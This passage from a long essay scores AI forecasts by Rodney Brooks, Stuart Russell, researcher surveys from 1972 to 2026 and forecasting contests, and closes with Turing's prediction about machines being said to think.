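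Brooks judged his prediction about conversation more harshly. He had expected that by 2025 companies would deploy a conversational program that remembered long-term context and did not fall into recognizable patterns. In 2026 he called this too optimistic, because language models had no proper memory beyond the text they were processing. By then the leading chatbots could save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations, so another judge might have given him at least partial credit.

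His most debatable verdict is on driverless taxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in only part of the city. By late 2025 Waymo, a Google company, was running cars without drivers throughout a 260-square-mile area from San Francisco to San Jose. Brooks still says his forecast is accurate, because remote staff can give instructions when a car can't handle a situation and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open.

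He calls such cases "hemming and hawing", a category he added seven years after making the forecasts. The distinction matters because companies had promised cars that would need no human help. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions in San Francisco while waiting for people to confirm what to do. But Brooks originally wrote only "driverless", and an ordinary passenger would probably say that such a service had arrived years before 2032. He did agree to count services like Waymo's for a related forecast, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he still expected to be right.

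The "no earlier than" label also favours a pessimist, because such a forecast fails only if the event comes too soon. In his mid-2026 edition, Brooks settled seven forecasts early. In six of them he had predicted that something would not happen before 2027 or 2028, and he marked these correct because the events were clearly not about to happen. In the seventh he had predicted that suborbital tourist flights would become more than weekly by 2026, which he conceded was too optimistic. One of the six concerned a robot that could help elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed. He had put it no earlier than 2028 but now thinks it is "much, much further away", so the forecast was marked correct even though his expectation was far off.

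Nineteen of Brooks's forecasts remain, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". They make his BBC prediction of intelligent robots by 2050 more precise. He expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none with any real idea of its own existence before 2050. In 2018 he thought an affordable robot that could get around almost any American home, despite steps and clutter, might be available from 2035. He now thinks even that date may be too early, because no laboratory has demonstrated such a robot. He plans to publish his last review on 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

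## Stuart Russell: forecasts that wait on breakthroughs

Brooks put a year on nearly all the forecasts he made in 2018. The British computer scientist Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has mostly avoided doing so. He expects human-level AI to arrive after researchers make several conceptual breakthroughs. He argues that because nobody can predict when breakthroughs will come, people should prepare for such machines without knowing the date.

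### "In my children's lifetime"

Russell has given a rough date when pressed. In January 2015 he told an off-the-record session of the World Economic Forum in Davos that superintelligent AI, which would surpass people at almost every kind of thinking, would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls that the *Daily Telegraph* reported this within two hours, with pictures of *Terminator* robots. The headline said that robots could overrun the human race "within a generation". Russell had meant about eighty years, which he considered more cautious than most AI researchers' estimates.

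His estimate hardly changed in the next few years. In *Q & A*, Russell (2016) held that superintelligence needed unpredictable breakthroughs as well as faster computers. In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews (Ford, 2018), he said that "when pressed" he would sometimes answer, "I expect AGI to happen in my children's lifetime". He admitted that this was a hedge, because medicine might make those lifetimes much longer, but said that AGI was probably not hundreds of years away. In 2019 he told Danny Fortson of the London *Times* that superintelligent machines would come "in my kid's lifetime", which Fortson took to mean 70 or 80 years. According to Fortson, Russell admitted that his estimate was probably wrong.

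Russell dated AGI in one interview and superintelligence in another, but he expects them to arrive close together, as Good did. He told Ford that a machine able to read at all could soon read every book ever written, which no person can do. His forecast is only about what machines can do, not whether they will be conscious. He told Fortson that if somebody gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back because he would have no idea where to start.

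The BBC chose Russell to give its annual Reith Lectures in 2021. He was the first computer scientist selected, according to *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research centre he founded. The BBC's *The Biggest Event in Human History* (2021) quotes the claim behind the first lecture's title, that success in AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and "perhaps the last event". This forecast is conditional and has no date.

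Russell has been more willing to estimate how many breakthroughs are missing. In an undated *Daily Telegraph* interview, reprinted by Gulf News, he said "at least half a dozen significant steps" remained. In about 2021 he guessed five or ten more, not a hundred, according to Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. In February 2026 he still thought several major breakthroughs were missing, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a podcast summary. His estimate therefore barely fell while language models transformed the field.

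### The abilities he thought were missing

Russell has doubts about deep learning because he regards a neural network as a large circuit, through which numbers pass in a fixed pattern. A programmer can state a general rule in a few lines of code, but a circuit has to represent each case separately. Russell told Ford that payroll software built as a circuit would be "billions of pages long".

Russell prefers probabilistic programming, in which people write what they know as a program that includes their uncertainty, and the computer combines it with data to draw conclusions. His group's language, BLOG, helps monitor nuclear tests. The researchers describe how seismic waves travel through the Earth and how noisy the detectors are. The system then infers from the raw signals which events probably caused them, including possible explosions.

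The objection about circuits applies only partly to language models. They write their answers one fragment at a time and can read what they have already written, so the text serves as a working memory. They can also write and run ordinary programs.

Russell told Ford that AI still lacked two abilities, understanding language and acting over long periods. In a November 2019 getAbstract interview, *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he added cumulative learning and a system's ability to direct its own thinking.

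| Ability | What Russell wanted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | read a chemistry textbook, then solve exam problems with the reasoning shown | largely achieved |
| Acting over long periods | form high-level actions and break them into smaller steps | good on some work at a computer, poor in robots |
| Cumulative learning | use old concepts to learn new ones instead of starting from scratch | partly achieved |
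| Directing its own thinking | spend computation on what is useful for the task | partly achieved |

Progress in language was the fastest. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on the American Advanced Placement chemistry exam, which includes written problems. It could do most of what Russell had asked for, although it was trained on far more than one textbook and does not turn language into the explicit structures of knowledge he had wanted.

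Russell's best dated forecast was about language. In February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, "I think this decade will be the decade where we figure out language." GPT-3 came out a few months later, and ChatGPT appeared less than three years after he spoke.

Progress on acting over long periods is harder to judge. Russell pointed out that AlphaZero looked 20 or 30 moves ahead, while typing one paragraph takes tens of millions of signals to the muscles. People cope by planning at several levels, such as deciding to fly to Paris and working out the details later. Russell wanted to know how a machine could invent such high-level actions for itself. Language models have mostly learned them from human writing, which often describes people booking flights and dividing projects into stages. That works well for programming and mathematics, but text contains little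 about which muscles to move.

Cumulative learning is also incomplete. A model can learn a new concept from an example in the conversation, save notes for later, and build on its own results within a single project. But the numbers adjusted during training normally stay fixed afterwards, so it does not absorb a year's experience as an employee would.

### Whether scaling supplied them

Russell told Ford that the missing breakthroughs "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines". This was wrong for language, or at least far too strong. Researchers had published the basic design of today's language models in 2017, a year before the interview, and the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came mostly from scale. A defender of Russell could say that language did need a new idea, but it had already arrived and few people had recognised its importance.

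The newer methods are harder to classify. Since 2024 developers have used rewards to train models to work through a problem at length before answering, and the models use more computation on harder problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists four sources of progress: training on text, training with rewards, more computation while answering, and software that lets models act as agents. He had predicted in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028. All four were still working in October 2026, and the models' abilities had improved faster than he expected.

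Todd's result is evidence that known methods can achieve more than Russell believed, but it does not show that they can reach human-level AI. It also does not settle whether teaching a model to reason at length was a conceptual breakthrough or an extension of known methods, and Russell has never given a rule for deciding such cases.

"I've never really bought into this scaling argument," Russell said in *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* (Hindustan Times, February 2026). He thought researchers were "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits. In another conditional forecast without a date, he predicted that the investment boom would collapse without major breakthroughs, because existing technology could not earn the return that $3 trillion of investment required.

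By November, Russell rated the technology's abilities much higher. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he said in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that AI systems were "already better mathematicians than all the math professors". This overstates the evidence, since a mathematician had steered the project. It is also hard to reconcile with his complaint in February, because the systems he now ranked above every professor were still neural networks. Either the paradigm was less limited than he had said, or mathematics depends less on the missing abilities than one would expect.

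Russell was right that progress would be uneven. In 2018 he told Ford that early AGI systems would be "very spiky in different directions", far better than people at some things and worse at others. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, used the same word for the systems of October 2026 in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Turner said they could solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades but still fell short in aspects of common sense. Russell had also suggested that superhuman tools for military and corporate strategy might come before machines that understood complex text, but machines that understood such text came first.

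### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favourite example is the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London the next day. It annoyed him, and while out walking he thought of the chain reaction. Russell told Ford that the prediction was "never" and "the truth was about 16 hours later".

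Physicists at the time fired protons at atoms. A proton and a nucleus both have a positive charge, so they repel each other, and nearly all the protons missed. The experimenters therefore spent far more energy than they released. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. Szilard realised that if one neutron could break a nucleus and release two more, the number of broken nuclei would double at each step. After 80 doublings there would be

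2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei,

which is about the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. He applied for a patent in 1934 and spent years looking at the wrong elements. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were surprised to find evidence that neutrons split uranium. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942. Szilard's idea may have taken 16 hours, but refuting Rutherford took nine years and required a second breakthrough, the discovery of fission.

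The details of the story are less certain than Russell makes them sound. The account of the walk comes from Szilard's recollections many years later, and no record from 1933 confirms the date. Rutherford was also right about the method he was describing, which has never produced useful power. The historian of physics John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less dismissive in private, since he advised Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, to keep an eye on nuclear research. In Russell's 2018 version of the story, Rutherford says "never", while in a version from about 2021 he is answering a journalist's question about the next 25 or 30 years. Rutherford was wrong in both versions, and the story still supports Russell's main point that the best expert in a field can dismiss something shortly before a colleague sees how to do it.

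### How often breakthroughs come quickly

One striking case shows that experts can be surprised, but not how often they are. There is a selection effect, because people remember Rutherford for being so wrong and forget the many experts who were right to call something impractical.

Fusion power is a useful comparison. By the 1930s physicists knew that the sun gets its energy by joining light nuclei, and in 1952 the United States exploded a bomb that did the same. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a conference in Geneva that people would control fusion for energy within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion fuel capsule than its lasers had delivered to the capsule, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fuel released. In late 2026 no fusion power station was supplying electricity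 to the public.

Russell gave Ford two main reasons to expect AGI fairly soon. Researchers understood the missing breakthroughs well enough to describe them, and many clever, well-funded people were working on them. Bhabha could have said much the same about fusion in 1955, so these reasons are little help in predicting when AGI will arrive.

The nuclear example also involves a single missing idea, while Russell thinks AI needs several. He told getAbstract that "these breakthroughs can happen overnight". One might, but several are unlikely to arrive together. He is more careful in *Human Compatible*, where he says AI could arrive suddenly if only one breakthrough were needed.

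Russell calls it "quite futile" to make a quantitative prediction, but his own figures are enough for a rough one. He told Ford that AI had seen about a dozen comparable breakthroughs in 60 years, or one every five years. Suppose that they keep coming at random at this average rate. In a period of *t* years one would expect *m* = *t*/5 breakthroughs, and the chance of getting at least *k* is

1 − e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2! + … + *m*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!).

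| Years ahead | Chance if five are needed | Chance if ten are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 440,000 | practically zero |
| 10 | 5% | less than 0.01% |
| 25 | 56% | 3% |
| 50 | 97% | 54% |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 96% |

On these assumptions, "my children's lifetime" is a very safe forecast and "overnight" is almost impossible. The assumptions are crude, because more researchers may produce ideas faster, one idea may solve several problems, and Russell said his list probably omitted one or two breakthroughs. But the table shows that the overall forecast can still be useful when individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, just as insurers can set a price without knowing which houses will burn down.

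### A forecast that is hard to prove wrong

Nobody can say Russell's forecast has failed until late this century. Whether AGI comes early or late, he can attribute the timing to how quickly the breakthroughs came. Turner, by contrast, said in October 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, so readers can check by spring 2028 whether it has arrived.

Russell would reply that nobody knows enough to give an exact date. That is a good reason to give a wide range, but not to leave out probabilities altogether. One claim in his forecast could be proved wrong sooner. He told the Carnegie Council he had "no doubt" that existing technology would not exceed human intelligence unless researchers solved several open problems, such as combining knowledge with learning. If companies reach human-level AI just by enlarging their existing systems, he will have been wrong. For this to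 be a fair test, he would have to say beforehand which new methods count as breakthroughs.

Some of his forecasts are easier to score. In 2018 he told Ford that "we'll be lucky" if engineers sufficiently solved the problem of self-driving cars within five years. By late 2023 Waymo's driverless cars were carrying passengers in parts of a few American cities, but not in the wide range of conditions he had in mind, so his doubt was justified.

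An encyclopedia article on *Human Compatible* cites two critics who questioned the forecast itself. The ethicist David Leslie was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a machine could surpass the generality of human intelligence while keeping a computer's speed, precision and programmability. Language models partly support her view, because they are more general than earlier programs but less exact and harder to control.

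The strongest case for Russell's kind of forecast is that it can guide decisions. He argues in *Human Compatible* that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait until the last year before acting. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but researchers don't know how human-level AI will work, and safety research based on wrong expectations may be wasted. Still, if preparation takes decades, starting early makes sense even when the probability of a large loss is modest.

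Russell has recommended measures that do not depend on a date. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September 2026, Russell said in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that merely slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted companies to be required to demonstrate that their systems were safe before going ahead, as aircraft makers are. It would be difficult to decide what counts as a demonstration, since Russell himself says that nobody knows how to control systems more intelligent than people.

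## Surveys of researchers, from 1972 to 2026

The surveys since 1972 give a fairer picture of what the field expected than Russell's estimates, which are one man's opinion. They collect answers to the same question from many researchers, including people who would never have published a date. Some also cover dozens of smaller tasks, for which people can already check the predictions.

### Michie's survey

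In 1972 Donald Michie, a robot researcher at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years (percentages are rounded).

No such machine existed by 1992 or 2022. ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of 2022, but it invented facts and often got simple arithmetic wrong. So 59% of the respondents were too early, and the other 42% have been right. That 42% would still be right if AGI arrived in 2026, as Brockman and Huang believe, because that is 54 years after the survey.

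If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly over the thirty years, the median respondent expected the machine after

20 + 30 × (50 − 27) ÷ 32 ≈ 42 years, or in about 2014.

That date was at least 12 years too early, but it was later than any that Simon, Good or Minsky had published. These three were the best-known forecasters of the period, and they were more optimistic than their colleagues.

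Michie seems not to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so they can't be given a Brier score. Someone who thought the machine 55% likely by 2022 would score 0.55² ≈ 0.30 and someone certain of it would score 1, but both could have given the same answer. The answers also don't show how many of the 42% expected the machine in 2030 and how many never expected it.

### Four editions of one survey

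The next expert survey on this question that Muehlhauser knew of was in 2005. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in which the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025).

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, began a larger series of surveys in 2016. She wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and repeated the survey in 2022. The 2023 and 2024 surveys covered six conferences and journals.

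*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording of the main question, which was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them. This is a higher standard than human-level AI, because machines have to beat people instead of matching them, and "every task" includes plumbing and surgery.

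A second question asked when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2035. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Edition | Respondents | Response rate | All tasks, 50% by | All occupations, 50% by | Gap |
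|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates in the last row come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Grace's team collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this edition the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, though the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 edition.

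The date for all tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then came 13 years closer in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years closer by the end of 2024. Good's date, by contrast, had moved later. Researchers surveyed in 2016 thought such a machine was 45 years away, while those surveyed in 2024 thought it was 18 years away. Even the newest figure predates the progress of 2025 and 2026.

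### Tasks and occupations

Respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 56 to 104 years later than every task. The two questions ought to have similar answers, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Changing the wording therefore made far more difference than eight years of news, which moved the date for all tasks by 19 years.

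Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about these hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have associated "occupations", but not "tasks", with physical work. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, even though the instructions told them not to.

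A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents were asked in what year a given probability would be reached, and the other half were asked how probable the outcome was by a given year. In 2023 the first group put an even chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. The published date gives the two versions equal weight, and the researchers do not know which is more accurate.

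The forecasts also depend on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey's first edition, reports that the median respondent saw an even chance of all occupations being fully automatable within 100 years, while averaging everyone's curves gave 122 years.

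Adamczewski combines the answers about tasks and occupations, and notes that people quote the date for tasks far more often. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, misstates the question about tasks by using Müller and Bostrom's much weaker standard of machines that do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

Most of the researchers surveyed work on narrower problems and may never have thought about the date until they received the survey, so 2042 is not the settled view of thousands of experts. The change in the dates is better evidence than the dates themselves, because the answers to both questions moved earlier after 2022 while the wording stayed almost the same.

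### Who answered

A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of the researchers had responded in 2023, and that people who were unconcerned about AI's risks might not have opened the invitation. If such people also expect slower progress, the published dates would be too early. Grace's team compared the response rates of the groups it could identify and found most of them similar. That is reassuring about those groups, but it doesn't show whether people with different opinions responded at different rates.

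The response rate fell to 10% in 2024, when the team wrote to 19,874 addresses. Another bias may push the dates the other way. According to Portfolio, the team thinks the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences Grace used.

Opinions differ between groups. In 2023 respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do all tasks 11 years sooner than the others did. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024, using the same definition as Grace's survey but recruiting through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected such machines by 2030, 12 years before the date from Grace's survey of about the same time.

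### Tasks from the 2016 survey

Grace also asked about 32 specific tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the answers with what AI had achieved by 2023. The table uses his dates, except for the Putnam mathematics competition, which has a more recent result. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, while the best student had scored 90.

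| Task | Even chance, 2016 survey | Even chance, 2022 survey | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
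| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

The 2016 answers impressed Alexander. He counted six tasks that the researchers had predicted too early and six too late. His own table differs slightly, showing that machines did six tasks sooner than expected and two on time, while eight were late or overdue. The grading is also subjective. He marks the transcription of accented speech as achieved in one table and not yet achieved in another.

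The 2022 survey looks much worse, but Alexander checked the results only a year later. By then, nine tasks had come sooner than the respondents expected, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of success so soon. No task could yet have come later than expected, because the earliest date the respondents had given for any task was 2024. The results therefore do not show that the respondents were generally too pessimistic.

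The survey did worse in other respects. Its list still included tasks that machines had already done. The respondents predicted that a machine would win at poker in five years, although a program had beaten leading professionals three years earlier. They also expected five tasks to take another four to ten years, but ChatGPT did them about three months later. The order in which they expected machines to do the tasks barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

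Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right instead of working out a date. He mentions Platt's law, a joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. If respondents had also kept the same number of years for smaller tasks, every date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas no date would have moved if they had kept to their original forecasts. The typical date moved by three years, halfway between these outcomes. If Alexander is right, the 2016 answers were partly lucky, because "about six years" happened to be right for several tasks.

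The largest errors were about mathematics. In 2023, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was proved in 2026. If Claude deserves enough of the credit, AI solved such a problem 24 years before that date.

### Forecasting contests

People who forecast regularly might do better than researchers who forecast only when somebody asks. On the website Metaculus, users forecast thousands of questions and receive scores when the answers are known. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. It compared the forecasts with a simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened on *s* out of *n* occasions, the rule gives the chance that it will happen next time as

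(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

The forecasters beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. Their advantage on AI was therefore 70% as large, although Alexander says it was only about half as large. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged an early contest in which forecasters predicted programs' scores on MATH, a set of school competition problems. They expected the best program to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%.

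Forecasters did much better in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts from AI Digest's survey after the year ended. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For a set of machine-learning research problems, the forecast was 1.1, on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts, and the result was 1.13. Forecasters underestimated scores by about 13 points on using a desktop computer and 20 points on hacking contests, and overestimated them by 7 points on fixing bugs in real software.

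Respondents' forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, though Epoch AI estimates that with a correct one they would still have expected only about $19 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

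The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. Forecasters gave 60% to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26.

A forecaster who answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but these results are less impressive than those on the benchmarks.

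### Panels and polls in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists and compares their views with the general public's. In 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave no more than 30%. If Claude's part in the Riemann proof counts, the event happened within about a year of the survey, and the score is 0.04 or better for the first group and 0.49 or worse for the second.

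The panel's forecasts of human-level AI are easy to misread. Nobody can look up whether progress has been "rapid", so the institute asks experts what share of the panel will later say it was. The average answer for 2030 was 23%. An expert certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23% if she expected that share of her colleagues to disagree. The institute's report first presented the figure as an ordinary probability. The institute later restored the original wording, as a commenter noted under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel.

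In June 2026 the institute published new results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its definition of AGI was a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it does arrive by then, the median expert gives it an even chance by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly

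0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

| Group | When asked | What they were dating | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences | December 2024 | machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Digest's respondents | about the end of 2024 | the same | 2030 |
| The institute's experts | spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
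| Superforecasters | spring 2026 | the same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | AI that passes four tests | 2032 |

The four Metaculus tests are a long Turing test, expert-level questions on many subjects, programming problems and assembling a model from instructions. A machine could pass all four and still be unable to do most jobs, which helps to explain the early date. Definitions do not fully explain the differences between dates, however, because the institute's experts left out physical work and still gave a later date than the conference authors who had included it.

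Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought it impossible. Just over half agreed with Russell that AGI would take a fundamental discovery. Even if the respondents were typical of similar researchers, the sample is so small that the share of that wider group who think AGI exists could easily be anything from 15% to 31%.

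People inside the leading companies expect faster progress. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults. Among the staff, 91% expected that by 2030 AI would be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but 5% of American workers, expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work. Anthropic's employees know the newest models well, but they have chosen to work on AI and many would profit from its success. Their jobs may also be easier to automate than a nurse's or a builder's.

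### From too early to too late

Simon, Good, Minsky and most of Michie's respondents expected too much too soon. Since 2016 forecasters have often expected progress in written language, programming and mathematics to take longer than it did. They still tended to be too early about laundry and some games. So the typical error has changed direction for skills a program can practise entirely on a computer, but not clearly for physical ones.

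This does not show that forecasts of human-level AI are now too late as well. The date of a machine that can do everything depends on the last skill machines master, not the average one. Suppose forecasters expect machines to master mathematics in 2040, office work in 2045 and nursing in 2060. If mathematics and office work come fifteen years early and nursing comes on schedule, a machine that can do all three still arrives in 2060.

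Researchers' answers suggest that they do not closely connect progress on specific tasks with the arrival of human-level AI. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved their forecasts for 32 smaller tasks an average of one year earlier, but moved their forecast for machines doing every task 13 years earlier. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did, but their forecasts were no more accurate. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because benchmark problems are tidier than real work. Its example is a test of machine-learning research whose tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike a real project with millions of lines of code.

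Errors in forecasts about programming could matter much more if AI systems take over AI research. Faster research might then bring forward the date for nursing too, and forecasts that treated each skill separately would all be too late. In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers thought AI could already speed up its own development in this way with little human help. Robots would still have to be built and tested in the physical world, where trials cannot run thousands of times faster than they do today.

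## Predictions that machines would be said to think

The surveys of researchers were mostly about what machines would be able to do, but Turing also predicted what people would say about them. Right after predicting how well computers would play the imitation game, he wrote that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

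This forecast is about what people say and how listeners respond, so anyone can check it without deciding whether machines have minds. The standard is high, because the forecast comes true only if hardly any educated listener would bother to object.

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, an essay written a few years after Turing's deadline, accuses him of contradicting himself. He began his paper by calling it absurd to settle by Gallup poll whether machines think, yet in his prediction he seems to treat a change in public opinion as important. The two passages are compatible, because he did not claim that the new usage would prove anything about machines. He thought the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and was predicting that people would stop arguing about it. He may also have hoped to make them stop sooner. In an introduction to Turing's paper,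 the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that Turing meant it less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda".

### Usage in 2000 and in 2026

The forecast had not come true by its date, around 2000. People did say then that a computer was "trying" or "wanting" to do something, but The New Atlantis argues that more and more of them knew they were speaking figuratively. A traveller whose hotel booking had vanished because "the computer goofed" would call it a thinking machine only as a joke. The essay offers no survey to support this, but it fits what Harnad (2001), a specialist, wrote in *Minds, Machines and Turing*. He said that all research on modelling the mind still dealt with "toy models" of fragments of human ability, and that Turing's chronology had been too optimistic.

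Turing himself noticed one source of resistance. He wrote that when someone explains how a machine might do something clever, people find the method "rather base" because it must be mechanical. Half a century later Martha Pollack, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, described the same habit among her colleagues. The New Atlantis quotes her complaint that once they solve a problem, they view the solution as "just another computer system". For Turing's forecast to come true, this habit had to fade within fifty years, and he gave no reason to expect that it would.

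By 2026, chatbots commonly displayed the word "thinking" while they worked on a problem, and OpenAI had named a 2025 model GPT-5 Thinking. Users can accept such a label without taking it literally, but people who claim that machines actually think still meet opposition. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that the accuracy of models trained to reason at length collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became complex enough. Critics replied that some of the puzzles had no solution and that others required longer answers than the models could write.

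That dispute was about solving problems, not feelings, yet neither side could assume that others would agree. The change in vocabulary that Turing predicted has therefore happened, about a quarter of a century late, but people who say that machines think are still contradicted.

### Simon's claim in the present tense

In his 1957 banquet talk, Simon announced that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn and that create". He said he did not aim to surprise or shock anyone, so he evidently expected some people to disagree.

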